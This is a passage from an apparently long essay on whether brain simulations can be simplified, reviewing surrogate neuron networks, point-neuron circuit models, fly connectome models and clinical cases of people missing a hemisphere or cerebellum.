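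People cite this result as evidence both that brains are hard to simulate and that simulations can be made to use less computing power. *In the Spotlight*, from ELSC, the brain research centre where the work was done, says that simulating one cortical neuron takes about 600–900 artificial "point neurons". St Jules (2021) infers in a forum post, *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons to simulate a single*, that people probably underestimate the computing power of animal brains compared with artificial networks. But Beniaguev and colleagues report that their network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the detailed model, and a summary on the Numenta forum puts the speedup at about 2,000-fold.

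These claims are compatible because they use different baselines. The network is much more complicated than an artificial neuron but might take less computation than a detailed simulation. Neither comparison measures how much computation the cell requires. Beniaguev and colleagues point out that the size of their network is only an upper limit, since a smaller one might exist that training did not find.

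*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) introduces the ELM neuron as an alternative to the earlier network. That network has no memory, so it must process a stretch of past input again for every millisecond it predicts. The ELM neuron keeps a fading trace of the input at each synapse and a small set of memory values. A network with one hidden layer updates these values at every step, and each value fades at its own learned rate.

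On the same data, the ELM neuron needed about 53,000 parameters, instead of 10 million, to reach the accuracy that Beniaguev and colleagues had treated as good enough. The Branch-ELM, a version that first adds up inputs from neighbouring synapses, needed about 8,000. The data have 1,278 input channels, so the Branch-ELM uses about six parameters per input, compared with one in a simple artificial neuron. The case for extreme complexity therefore depended largely on the choice of network.

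The result also supports scale separation within this cell. The detailed model has thousands of variables, but the ELM neuron needed only 10 to 20 memory values, plus the synaptic traces, to predict the spikes accurately. This is still many more than the two variables in Izhikevich's model.

### Less arithmetic or better chips?

A surrogate can run faster than the detailed model without doing less computation. The surrogate is a neural network, which suits graphics chips because they perform thousands of similar calculations at once, while researchers often time the detailed model on an ordinary processor. Estimates that assume a brain simulation runs on graphics chips already include any speedup that comes only from this difference in hardware.

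A rough count of operations separates the two effects. The detailed layer 5 cell has 642 compartments, and each dendritic compartment has 12 types of ion channel. The original Hodgkin–Huxley model has two gated channels, so each compartment should take about six times as much work, or 720 operations per step. The whole cell then takes about 460,000 operations per step, or 5–18 million per simulated millisecond at 10 to 40 steps per millisecond. The networks need about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each millisecond, and the ELM versions need a few thousand more operations for the synaptic traces.

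| Model | Operations per simulated millisecond | Saving in arithmetic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detailed layer 5 cell | 5–18 million | – |
| Network of Beniaguev and colleagues | 20 million | none |
| ELM neuron | 110,000 | 40–170 times |
| Branch-ELM neuron | 20,000 | 230–900 times |

By this count, the network that people cite as proof of an efficient replacement saves no arithmetic. A program that skipped silent inputs would need fewer operations, but most of the reported speed-up probably comes from the hardware and from processing many milliseconds at once. The ELM neuron does need less computation.

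Simulating all 86 billion neurons in a human brain as Branch-ELMs would take about 1.7×10¹⁸ FLOP/s in real time. That is roughly a thousandth of the estimate for a human brain simulated in as much detail as the Fugaku mouse cortex, and about the measured speed of El Capitan. The figure assumes about 1,300 inputs per cell, somewhat fewer than the human average. Using Branch-ELMs would not reduce the memory needed to store each synapse, which was the largest requirement left after event-driven updating.

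A newer method has produced even larger speed-ups. In *NOBLE*, Ghafourpour, Duruisseaux and colleagues (2025) used a neural operator, a network that turns one whole function into another, to predict the voltage at the cell body of a human inhibitory neuron over the next half second from the current injected into it. They trained it on 50 versions of a detailed model, all fitted to the same cell. The network also receives two numbers that specify which version to imitate. These are the current at which the version starts to fire and how steeply its firing rate then rises.

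NOBLE's headline speed-up is 4,200-fold. The conventional solver took 36,200 seconds to produce 10,000 voltage traces, one at a time. NOBLE took 157 seconds to produce them one at a time, which is 230 times faster, and 8.6 seconds in batches of 1,000. Batching therefore accounts for a factor of 18, and moving to a graphics card accounts for part of the remaining factor of 230. Given its network structure, NOBLE should need roughly 0.3 billion operations per trace. The solver probably needs a few billion, given that it takes 3.6 seconds per trace, so the saving in arithmetic may be only about tenfold.

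The follow-up study, *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale* (Ghafourpour, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), supports this reading. It reports speed-ups of 1,940-fold without batching and 3,640-fold in batches of five. Its network has eight times as many parameters as NOBLE and needs more arithmetic per trace, yet without batching it ran about eight times faster on the same type of graphics card. The timings evidently depend heavily on how well the software uses the chip.

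Some of this speed would also be lost inside a simulated brain. These neural operators can produce a whole trace at once because they receive the full input current in advance. In a circuit, each neuron's input depends on the recent activity of other neurons, so the program has to advance them all together in short steps. It could still batch many neurons of the same type, but it could not calculate half a second of one cell's activity in a single pass.

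Building NOBLE takes a modest amount of computing once the detailed models exist. At the solver's speed, generating its 75,600 training traces took about 76 hours, and training took another four days on one graphics chip. The surrogate saves 3.6 seconds per trace, so it would make up for that computing time after simulating about 24 hours of one neuron's activity. Fitting the detailed models took far more computing, about 600,000 processor-hours for this one cell.

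### Unfamiliar inputs and rare events

A surrogate inside a brain will receive inputs that were not in its training data. Beniaguev and colleagues tested how well a surrogate handles such inputs, using a single branch with nine synapses. They trained a small network on random inputs, then activated the synapses one after another at regular intervals, a pattern that almost never occurs at random. The network's predictions of the peak voltage had a correlation of 0.99 with the detailed model's. The 2021 version reports that the network for the whole cell also generalised well to inputs far outside its training data.

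How convincing this is depends on the error measure. The main measure, the AUC, is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to one without. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The surrogate scored 0.991, but even with a score this high, false alarms can outnumber real spikes when spikes are rare. The cell fired about once per second, leaving about 999 silent milliseconds for each spike. At the threshold used to predict spikes, 0.2% of the silent milliseconds became false alarms, or about two for every real spike. Some were probably near misses, since a prediction one millisecond early or late also counts as a false alarm.

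Kim, Ujfalussy and Lengyel (2023), in *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, show what such a measure can miss. They simulated a neuron from the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, giving it inputs like those it would receive as an animal ran around a circular track. Most synapses were scattered over the dendrites, but 240 of the 2,000 excitatory ones formed clusters. These clusters set off brief sodium spikes in the dendrites, and the spikes reached the cell body as small bumps in voltage.

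Simple models predicted 96–98% of the variation in the voltage at the cell body, but they systematically missed these bumps. The bumps strongly influenced when the cell fired. When Kim and colleagues removed them from the voltage, they predicted the cell's spike times much less accurately. A measure similar to the AUC showed no difference between the voltage with and without the bumps, because the many milliseconds without spikes dominated it.

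Predicting the bumps separately was harder, and even models with more than two layers explained less than 70% of their variation. In the best ones, each group of synapses had its own changing internal state, which allowed a brief response to a lasting input.

The finding comes from one simulated cell in which the experimenters placed the clusters themselves. Makarov and colleagues note that recent recordings from living animals suggest isolated dendritic events are much rarer than earlier work implied. Rare events can still matter if they occur when an animal recognises a place or stores a memory. Makarov and colleagues also describe evidence that clustered synapses help link memories. Random inputs would contain few such clusters, so researchers who train a surrogate on random inputs should test it separately on clustered ones.

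A more basic limitation is that NOBLE and its successor accept only steady currents that switch on and off, a standard laboratory test. They have no synapses, so neither could yet replace a neuron in a circuit. Even with these simple inputs, NOBLE was less accurate on versions of the same cell left out of its training. On ten such versions, its voltage error rose from about 2% to 12%, and its spike-count error rose from 3% to 9%. When the training set contained 20 versions of the cell instead of 50, the spike-count error reached 45%.

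The 2026 network was trained on 16 cells of one human type and was mostly accurate on new currents. But near the threshold for firing, it predicted no firing in 9% of the cases where the detailed model fired, compared with at most 0.02% elsewhere. Neurons in a brain are often close to this threshold, so tests with strong currents can make a surrogate look more accurate than it would be in use.

Success with a rat neuron may not carry over to human neurons. According to *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a modelled human cell from the upper layers of the cortex could produce about 25 independent NMDA spikes at once, compared with 14 in a rat cell. Some human dendrites also respond to either of two inputs but not to both together. The ELM results do not show how many memory values a model of such a cell would need.

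### Simulated and real cells

Almost all these tests measure how closely a simplified model matches a detailed one. That is the right standard for premise 2, which concerns simplifying a simulation that already exists, but it cannot show whether the detailed model behaves like the living cell.

The table gives the 2026 study's errors for fast-firing inhibitory neurons from the human cortex. The surrogate columns compare the network with the detailed models, and the last column compares repeated recordings from the same living cell with each other.

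| Measure | Surrogate, familiar cells | Surrogate, new cells | Detailed model against real cell | Real cell against itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voltage | 1.7% | 7.9% | 13.0% | 4.4% |
| Number of spikes | 19% | 53% | 43% | 47% |
| Pace of firing (inverse of the gap between spikes) | 17% | 75% | 47% | 23% |
| Height of spikes | 8.7% | 17.9% | 16.4% | 4.3% |

For familiar cells, the surrogate adds less error than the detailed model already has. The detailed models give the same output every time, so the noise-level test has to use the living cell's variation as its baseline. By that standard, the surrogate passes on every measure except spike height for familiar cells, but fails on all four measures for new cells. The detailed model passes only on the number of spikes when compared with the living cell. The baseline is uncertain because each cell had only one or two recordings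 for comparison, but the results suggest that the detailed model is often the larger source of error.

Ghafourpour and colleagues suggest that improving the detailed model, or training surrogates directly on enough recordings, may matter as much as making surrogates match the model more closely. Direct training would remove the need for a detailed simulation, at least for single neurons, but there is currently too little data. For the main cell in the NOBLE study, experimenters had one recording at each of nine current strengths, while the detailed models supplied 75,600 training traces. A surrogate trained on those traces also learns the detailed models' mistakes.

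## Evidence from circuits and whole nervous systems

Even a good reduced neuron model produces some spikes at the wrong times. In a simulated brain, those errors become input to thousands of other cells, where they may cancel out or grow.

Mistakes that vary at random from cell to cell mostly cancel. Suppose a neuron receives 1,000 equally strong inputs, and simplification makes each of them about 20% too strong or too weak at random. The total is then off by only about 20%/√1,000, or 0.6%. A mistake that all the cells share does not cancel, and loops in the circuit can amplify it. In the simplest description of a group of neurons that excite one another, the group's activity r is the outside input I plus a fraction k of the activity itself:

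r = I + kr, which gives r = I/(1 − k)

If k is 0.9, the loops multiply the input by 10. If every simplified neuron responds 2% too weakly, k falls to 0.882 and the loops multiply the input by only 8.5, so the group loses 15% of its activity. The loss grows as k approaches 1, where activity sustains itself without input.

### Replacing every neuron in a piece of cortex

In *Automated point-neuron simplification of data-driven microcircuit models*, Rössert, Pozzorini and colleagues (2016) simplified the Blue Brain Project's model of a piece of rat cortex, the circuit in which Nolte and colleagues later measured chaos. They automatically replaced all 31,346 compartment models with point neurons, without having to work out what each cell was for.

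The procedure first moves every synapse from the dendrites to the cell body. A signal from a distant dendrite normally reaches the cell body late and weakened, so the program passes each synapse's current through a filter that imitates the journey:

τ di_soma/dt = −i_soma + w i_syn

Here i_syn is the current at the original synapse, i_soma is the current delivered to the cell body, τ sets the delay, and w sets the strength. Rössert and colleagues found τ and w by adding test signals at different places on the detailed cells while the cells received realistic background input. For the farthest dendrites, the filter had to weaken signals by more than 90%, and τ reached 35 milliseconds.

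The second step fits a point neuron with 14 parameters to each cell. It is an integrate-and-fire neuron with an added current and a variable firing threshold. Both change after a spike, and the changes then fade. The data for each cell came from 240 seconds of simulated activity, 180 for fitting and 60 for testing. The fit failed for 6,412 cells, about a fifth of the total, so the program gave each of them the model of a randomly chosen cell of the same class.

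The circuit's behaviour depends on the calcium around the cells, which makes synapses more reliable. At low concentrations the neurons fire fairly independently, and above about 1.3 millimolar they burst in unison. Rössert and colleagues fitted the simplified neurons at 1.25 millimolar, a concentration at which the circuit is meant to resemble a living brain, then repeated many of the experiments used to validate the detailed model.

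| Test | Simplified circuit compared with the detailed one |
| --- | --- |
| Calcium level at which bursts begin | nearly the same |
| Average activity in the fitted state | good agreement |
| Order and timing of responses to a whisker movement | very similar, except in some inhibitory cells |
| Peak response near the incoming signal | 25% lower |
| Spread of the response to the edge of the circuit | much weaker |
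| Distance over which correlations fade | 176 micrometres instead of 284 |
| Activity when the background input is weaker | too high |
| Activity between bursts | does not fall to zero, as it should |

The first few rows are encouraging because individual neurons largely kept their response patterns even though a fifth of their neighbours were stand-ins. The random errors seem to have cancelled, much as in the calculation above.

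The weaker response and its poor spread look more like a shared error amplified by loops in the circuit. Rössert and colleagues describe the simplified circuit as slightly further than the original from the point where its neurons burst in unison. Adding calcium partly corrected for this. Certain precisely timed, recurring sequences of three spikes were too rare in the simplified circuit, but became more common than in the original once the calcium level was within 0.02 millimolar of the bursting point. Correlations between groups of neurons were harder to restore, and Rössert and colleagues conclude that this loss is real. They could not tell whether all point neurons have this fault or only the kind they used.

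The lost correlations may matter more than the 25% drop in response. Many forms of plasticity strengthen a synapse when the two cells it connects fire together, so a circuit with weaker correlations could learn different things from the same experience. This experiment could not test that because the detailed model had no long-term plasticity.

It also does not provide a reduction factor. Both versions ran in the same simulator, and Rössert and colleagues report no speed-up. They expected most of the gain to come from merging synapses of the same type with similar delays, which would cut the synaptic processes in each cell from thousands to at most 36. In tests on single cells, merging increased the error only moderately.

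### Two versions of the mouse visual cortex

Billeh, Cai and colleagues at the Allen Institute made a similar comparison in the mouse. *Systematic Integration of Structural and Functional Data into Multi-Scale Models* describes two versions of a model of the primary visual cortex, one built from compartment models of neurons and the other from point neurons. According to the Allen Institute for Brain Science's *About the model*, every neuron in one version has an exact counterpart in the other, with the same position, inputs and outputs. When given the same visual stimuli that awake mice had been shown, the two versions performed similarly "at the level of firing rate distributions".

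Matching a firing-rate distribution is a lenient standard, because the distribution shows how many neurons fire at each rate but not which ones. Billeh and colleagues also tuned the networks to match experimental data. Their result therefore shows that a point-neuron version of this circuit can have realistic firing rates. It is weaker evidence that one can derive such a version from the detailed model without more data from the animal.

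An earlier model of one layer of the same area, with 45,000 neurons, gave a more mixed result. *Visual physiology of the layer 4 cortical circuit in silico* reports that the model reproduced many observations, including the effects of switching neurons on or off with light. After "extreme simplification", it still performed satisfactorily on many measurements but agreed less closely with experimental values. The rules for which neurons connect to which were critical to matching the experiments. If wiring matters more than the detail inside each cell, premise 2 is more plausible, because simulating dendrites and channels takes most of the arithmetic in a compartment model.

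### Networks of trained surrogates

Point-neuron models leave out dendrites. In *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons*, Oláh, Pedersen and Rowan (2022) tried to keep the dendrites' effects by using surrogates, neural networks trained to reproduce the behavior of detailed neuron models. Their network predicts a cell's voltage one millisecond ahead from the previous 64 milliseconds of voltage and synaptic input. Each prediction becomes part of the next input, so the network can run indefinitely inside a circuit, unlike surrogates that need the whole input in advance.

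Feeding predictions back in this way is a hard test. Oláh and colleagues tried five kinds of network on a simple one-compartment neuron that fires spikes, and four of them drifted to a constant average voltage. The fifth worked, and 84% of the spikes it predicted were real, while it predicted 91% of the real spikes. On a detailed layer 5 cell, these figures fell to 68% and 67%.

The speed-ups are large. The table gives the time needed to simulate 100 milliseconds of activity in unconnected layer 5 cells. Some of the figures for large numbers of cells are extrapolations.

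| Cells | Detailed model, ordinary processor | Surrogate, ordinary processor | Surrogate, graphics chip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 186 seconds | 4.7 seconds | 1.0 second |
| 50 | 1.6 hours | 14 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| 5,000 | 7.3 days | 15 minutes | 12 seconds |

For 5,000 cells, the surrogate is about 52,000 times faster on a graphics chip and 700 times faster on an ordinary processor. Even the factor of 700 probably overstates how much computation the surrogate saves. The detailed cell took 186 seconds, while Amsalem and colleagues' detailed layer 5 cell took under 6 seconds for the same length of activity. The cells and computers differ, but much of the speedup may come from a slow baseline. Even the one-compartment version of the surrogate has about two million parameters. By the rough count in the previous section, it needs at least 4 million operations per simulated millisecond,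 compared with 5–18 million for a detailed layer 5 cell, so it reduces the arithmetic at most fivefold.

Oláh and colleagues then connected 150 surrogates into a circuit and simulated 250 milliseconds of its activity in 21 seconds. They give 55 hours as the time for 150 detailed cells, which makes the surrogates 9,300 times faster. The 55 hours appear to include a long warm-up to let the channels settle. Without the warm-up, their other timings imply that the detailed cells would take about 12 hours, making the surrogates about 2,000 times faster.

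The detailed cells in that comparison were unconnected and served to measure running time, so they provide no standard for the circuit's activity. This gap is serious because the surrogate circuit was very sensitive to the strength of excitation. When Oláh and colleagues set excitation to 75% of its normal strength, the circuit produced an average of 18 spikes before any stimulus arrived. At 125% it produced 389. A surrogate that responded slightly too strongly to excitation could therefore push the whole circuit from quiet into continuous firing, and a test on single cells might not reveal the error. In their commentary on the work, *A faster way to model neuronal circuitry*, Davison and Appukuttan (2022) call for more study of the trade-off between performance and accuracy.

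### Changing the neurons in a model that can count

None of these circuits does anything one could call thinking, but Spaun does, in a modest way. It is a model of 2.5 million integrate-and-fire neurons with a simulated eye and arm, and it performs eight tasks, such as copying a handwritten digit, recalling a list and completing a pattern. Henry Markram of the Blue Brain Project dismissed it as "not a brain model" because its neurons were so simple.

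Eliasmith, Gosmann and Choo (2016), in *BioSpaun*, responded by putting more complicated neurons into Spaun, each with 20 compartments and nine types of ion channel. They placed these cells first in the visual area that identifies digits, then in part of the frontal cortex that keeps track of the current task. The new cells were noisier. In a small test circuit that only passed on a signal, the error was 0.21 with the detailed cells and 0.10 with the simple ones. But Spaun still recognised 94% of digits, and its performance at counting and recalling lists did not noticeably change.

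This is a rare comparison of how detailed and simple neurons affect cognition, and it supports the idea that cognition doesn't have to depend on what goes on inside a cell. But Eliasmith and colleagues designed the cognition into the circuit. Their method starts with a function, such as storing a digit, and calculates which connections will make a population of neurons perform it. The method can account for how each type of neuron responds, so the connections suit whichever cells the circuit contains. In an evolved brain, the connections and dendrites developed together, and the dendrites may do some of the computation. Putting detailed neurons into a circuit designed for simple ones is therefore an easier test than putting simple neurons into a circuit that evolved with detailed ones.

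Eliasmith and colleagues then simulated tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks sodium channels. In the visual area, blocking half the channels hardly affected digit recognition, but with 72% blocked, accuracy was at chance. In the frontal area, blocking only about 20% disrupted the model's memory of the task it was doing. It began counting, then stopped without giving an answer. In list recall, it did no better than chance after the second item.

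The visual circuit mostly passes signals forward, whereas the frontal one holds information by sending activity in loops. The difference in their resistance fits the earlier formula. A reduced model may therefore need more accurate neurons for working memory than for vision, and testing only vision would be misleading.

The original Spaun has no sodium channels for tetrodotoxin to block, so it could not have predicted the drug's effects. Without the drug, it looked the same as the version with detailed neurons on every task. Nobody has checked the predicted effects in a living brain, so they illustrate how two matching models could diverge but don't establish how tetrodotoxin affects human counting.

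### Whole brains from wiring maps

Researchers who model whole animal brains skip the detailed simulation. They start from a connectome, model every neuron very simply and compare the result directly with the animal. If the two match, much of the detail inside neurons is unnecessary for the behaviour in question.

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) did this for the adult fruit fly brain, with 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses. The model's neurons are all integrate-and-fire neurons that differ only in their connections. When one fires, the input to each cell it contacts goes up or down in proportion to the number of synapses between them, then fades over about 5 milliseconds. A cell fires when its voltage rises 7 millivolts above rest. Shiu and colleagues took nearly every value from earlier studies of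 flies and left one free parameter, the strength of a single synapse, which is the same throughout the brain.

The model predicts one feeding reflex well. When sugar touches a hungry fly's mouthparts, the fly extends its proboscis, its feeding tube. Activating the sugar-sensing neurons in the model activates the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis. This happened in every run with the real wiring, but in only 1 of 100 runs after Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths.

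The researchers also used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time. The model predicted that 11 of these types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. It missed another 4 that also had this effect. The model was right about 101 of the 106 types (95%), but always predicting no effect would have been right for 87%. Its positive predictions are more impressive, because 10 of the 11 were correct when only 14 of the 106 types had any effect.

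Across all the experiments, 91% of 164 predictions held, or 84% without the screen of 106 types. Biologists had thought that one group of taste neurons attracted flies to weak salt, but the model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from extending its proboscis to strong sugar. Experiments confirmed both predictions. The model also identified the main neurons in a separate circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae.

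The errors arise partly because neurons in the model are silent until excited, so activating an inhibitory neuron has no effect unless other cells are already firing. In a real brain, inhibiting an inhibitory cell can release the cells it was holding back. The model failed to identify one type of neuron that probably works this way, and another that seems to act through neuropeptides, slow chemical signals that can travel beyond the synapse. Shiu and colleagues do not expect the model's absolute firing rates or precise timing to be accurate. They mostly tested whether a neuron matters for a reflex at all, which is far easier than predicting how an animal will behave over the next minute. The model also cannot learn, because its connections never change.

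Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, fitted more parameters. They modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. Neurons of the same type share the same settings, which leaves 734 unknown parameters. Nobody had measured these, so they set the values by training the model to estimate motion in film clips, without using any recordings of neural activity.

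The researchers repeated the training 50 times from different starting points and compared the ten best models with 26 published studies. Some neurons in the fly respond when light gets brighter and others when it gets darker. Taken together, the ten models gave the right preference for all 32 neuron types where it is known, and the best single model was right for 30. The models also identified the cells that respond to movement in a particular direction.

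In further tests, models with the full wiring but random values for the 734 unknowns still predicted the preference for brighter or darker light well, but predicted direction poorly. Trained models that included only which types of cell connect, without the detailed pattern of connections, did badly. So the wiring alone determines these neurons' preference for brighter or darker light, but their preference for direction also depends on settings that a scan of dead tissue does not reveal.

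In both fly models, the experimenters control what the neurons receive. A living animal's movements change what it senses next, which gives errors another way to grow or be corrected. BAAIWorm, a model of the worm *C. elegans*, includes this feedback loop. As *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes it, the simulated surroundings drive the worm's sensory neurons, and its motor neurons drive muscles that bend its body. The model covers only 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, although biologists first mapped the worm's wiring in 1986. This slow progress suggests that the number of neurons is not the main obstacle.

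### Circuits that agree until conditions change

None of these comparisons shows whether a matching model would still match under untested conditions. The most worrying evidence comes from Eve Marder's laboratory at Brandeis University, which studies the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons that drives a crab's stomach muscles. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of one of the ganglion's rhythms, varying the ion channels and synapses. Widely different combinations produced almost indistinguishable rhythms.

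Real crabs seem to differ in the same way. When the laboratory warmed ganglia from different animals, the rhythm got faster but kept its pattern up to about 23°C. At higher temperatures it broke down in different ways in different animals. Tolerance of acid also varied widely between crabs.

For example, suppose a cell's firing depends on the total of two currents, a and b. In one cell a is 8 and b is 2, and in another a is 2 and b is 8. Both totals are 10, so the cells behave alike. If warming increases a by 50% and b by 10%, the first total rises to 14.2 and the second to 11.8. Nobody could have distinguished the two cells from recordings of firing alone at the original temperature, however many they made.

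Researchers who fit a reduced model are in the same position. Training can produce any combination of settings that gives the right answers under the training conditions, and there may be a great many. A person's brain has to cope with fever, hunger, anaesthesia, coffee and lack of sleep, each of which alters channels and synapses throughout the brain at once. A model that passes the noise-level test in a calm, rested state could still have a seizure the first time it simulates a fever. The rat circuit showed mild signs of this problem. Its neurons were fitted to data that included periods of weaker background input, yet the assembled circuit was still too active when the input was weak.

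Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied a related problem mathematically in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*. They trained one artificial network, the "student", to reproduce the activity of another, the "teacher". Both had the same connections, but the properties of their individual neurons and synapses could differ. They found that the wiring alone often does not determine what the network does.

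The formula for loops makes this less surprising if k depends on both the wiring and how strongly each neuron responds to its input. Two circuits with the same wiring can then have different values of k. With k at 0.5, the loops double a signal, and the activity fades soon after the signal ends. With k at 0.99, they multiply it by 100, and the activity lasts 50 times longer. The first circuit responds briefly and the second holds a memory, but they would look the same in a connectome.

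This result weakens premise 1 more than premise 2. Someone who builds the first simulation from a scan has the wiring but must guess many of the other settings, whereas someone who simplifies a finished simulation can look up every setting and record every neuron. According to *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*, theoretical work shows that activity from even a small subset of neurons can determine which of the possible behaviours is correct.

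The crab results affect both premises. The first simulation might match a living brain in every state its builders checked but be wrong in others, and the reduced model would have those errors as well as new ones from the simplification. Recording more neurons in the same state would not fix this. The detailed simulation is easier to test in other states than a living person, because researchers can simulate a fever or block its sodium channels without hurting a person or an animal, though the ethics are less simple if the simulation is conscious.

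Work on smaller models suggests that training on disturbances is worthwhile. *Mapping model units to visual neurons reveals population code for social behaviour* describes a network trained on the courtship of male fruit flies, including flies in which experimenters had silenced one type of visual neuron at a time. For each silenced type, the network's matching unit was switched off, and the network was trained to reproduce the resulting change in the flies' behaviour. It was not trained on neural recordings, but its units' responses largely matched those of real neurons in the five types the researchers then recorded.

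Simulating each new state adds to the one-time cost. Rössert and colleagues used 240 seconds of activity to fit their neurons around a single state. At the Blue Brain Project's rate of energy use, simulating that much activity would take about $53,000 of electricity for a circuit of 10 million neurons and roughly half a billion dollars for a human brain. Covering ten states would cost around $5 billion if researchers had to simulate the whole brain each time, so they would do most of this work on pieces of the brain. States that develop over weeks, such as chronic stress, would be far more expensive.

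Researchers can't anticipate every condition, so a reduced model's behaviour under new conditions also matters. In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues compared standard artificial networks with networks that had some biological constraints. The constrained networks better predicted the effects of disturbing neurons with light, which their training had not included. This favours reductions that keep recognisable neurons and their wiring over distillation into an unrelated network, even though distillation could greatly reduce the computation needed to run the model.

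## Evidence from living brains: lost tissue, drugs and learning

Living brains have survived with more tissue missing than anyone has tried removing from a detailed simulation. Some people have only one cerebral hemisphere, and a few have no cerebellum. If they think much as other people do, a large part of the brain might be surplus, which would favour premise 2. But these cases could justify only a small reduction in computation, and nearly all of these people had years to adapt through plasticity, which most brain models leave out.

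### One hemisphere

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one cerebral hemisphere to stop a child's severe epilepsy. Pulsifer, Brandt and colleagues (2004), in *The Cognitive Outcome of Hemispherectomy in 71 Children*, followed patients who had the operation at an average age of 7.2. About five years later, the average IQ was in the 70s for children whose epilepsy came from a blood-vessel injury or from Rasmussen's encephalitis, an inflammation of one hemisphere, and in the 30s for children with malformed cortex, compared with a population average of 100.

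The operation itself typically changed their scores little, but this doesn't show that a healthy hemisphere is dispensable, because the surgeons removed diseased tissue that was disrupting the rest of the brain. *IQ changes after pediatric epilepsy surgery*, a review covering many kinds of operation, found that 207 of 327 children with individual results had a higher IQ afterwards, which nobody would expect from removing healthy cortex. Many functions had also been lost before the surgery. According to Cleveland Clinic's *Seizure freedom is the best single predictor of functional outcome*, almost all these children already have weakness on one side of the body, with no useful function in that hand.

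Some patients with one hemisphere do very well. Of the four adults studied in *Reorganization of the Social Brain* (Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues, 2021), three had an average IQ of 93.7, against 98.8 in the comparison group. Small groups like this can be unrepresentative, because people with severe disabilities rarely take part in long scanning sessions. *Modified Vertical Parasagittal Sub-Insular Hemispherotomy* describes a surgical series of 23 patients, of whom two finished university and six had impairments too severe for any social integration.

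Researchers in Pittsburgh tested word and face recognition in about 40 people who had lost a hemisphere in childhood. In an interview for Pitt Med's *Overheard*, they said that patients with 50% of a brain still perform at roughly 80% accuracy. This result has been widely reported, but guessing would score 50%, because the task was to judge whether two words or two faces were the same. Gorelova notes in *Word and Face Recognition Can Be Adequately Supported With Half a Brain* that accuracy was also significantly below that of the comparison group. More surprisingly, it made no difference which hemisphere remained, although in most adults the left specialises in words and the right in faces.

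The remaining hemisphere takes time to acquire the missing abilities. *Language after Hemispherotomy in Rasmussen Syndrome* (Varadkar and Tisdall, 2016) describes six children who lost the use of the left hemisphere between the ages of 4 and 8. Their verbal comprehension took 3 to 8.3 years to reach the normal range, and they remained weak at judging grammar, repeating words and producing sentences.

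Youth probably helps recovery after the loss of a hemisphere, but the evidence is mixed. *Adaptive Neuroplastic Responses in Early and Late Hemispherectomized Monkeys* summarises research in which recovery was greater after early operations, while *Characterizing Cognitive and Neuropsychological Outcomes Following Pediatric Hemispherectomy* found that age at surgery did not predict cognitive outcome. Adult brains can also reorganise. Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022), in *Case Report*, scanned a high-functioning man six years after a stroke and surgery had left him with one working hemisphere. All seven brain networks they examined in that hemisphere were more strongly linked to one another than in 20 healthy people.

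Deleting a hemisphere from a finished adult simulation would therefore resemble a massive stroke. The model would lose movement and vision on one side, and probably most of its language if the left hemisphere were deleted. Engineers could let it relearn for several simulated years, but only if its learning rules were accurate. The simulation would also shrink by a factor of 2 at best, because half the cerebral cortex has about a tenth of the brain's neurons and no more than half its synapses.

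### No cerebellum

The cerebellum looks like a more promising target because it holds over half the brain's neurons. In *Two Curious Cases of Complete Cerebellar Agenesis*, Leck and Pickett (2021) describe a 55-year-old accountant and a 70-year-old retired mechanic who had no cerebellum. Both had worked for a living, and doctors discovered the absence only when the patients came in with back pain and headaches. But the accountant had developed late as a child and had broken bones in numerous falls. The mechanic left school after the fifth grade and had a profound, lifelong speech impairment.

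Other people born with little or no cerebellum have been more impaired. *Clinical and MRI findings of cerebellar agenesis in two living adult patients* (2016) reports mild intellectual disability in one person and moderate disability in the other. In *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria*, Costanzo, Zanni and colleagues (2022) followed a girl with very little cerebellum for ten years. Her IQ was 73 at age 5, then 65, 71 and 52 at age 15. She also had a malformed cortex, epilepsy and two rare gene variants, so the missing cerebellum may explain only part of the decline.

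Researchers disagree about whether anyone escapes unharmed. Costanzo and colleagues cite earlier reports of people without intellectual disability, including a 58-year-old woman. Fiez and Stoodley (2024), in *Small but Mighty*, call the unaffected patient a "neuromyth" and write that every well-studied case had both motor and cognitive impairments. Leck and Pickett found only 17 earlier published cases, several of them infants, so a few thorough examinations could change what researchers conclude.

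Leaving out the cerebellum would also save less than you would expect from its share of the brain's neurons. Most of its neurons are granule cells with only about four inputs each, and by a rough count it has a few per cent of the brain's synapses. Without it, the simulation would do less arithmetic but need almost as much memory, and memory is the tighter limit.

### The hydrocephalus stories

In hydrocephalus, fluid builds up inside the brain and stretches it outwards. Roger Lewin's 1980 article in *Science*, *Is Your Brain Really Necessary?*, described patients of the British paediatrician John Lorber. One was a mathematics student with an IQ of 126 and, according to Lorber, "virtually no brain". Lorber estimated that the layer of the student's brain tissue under the skull was about a millimetre thick.

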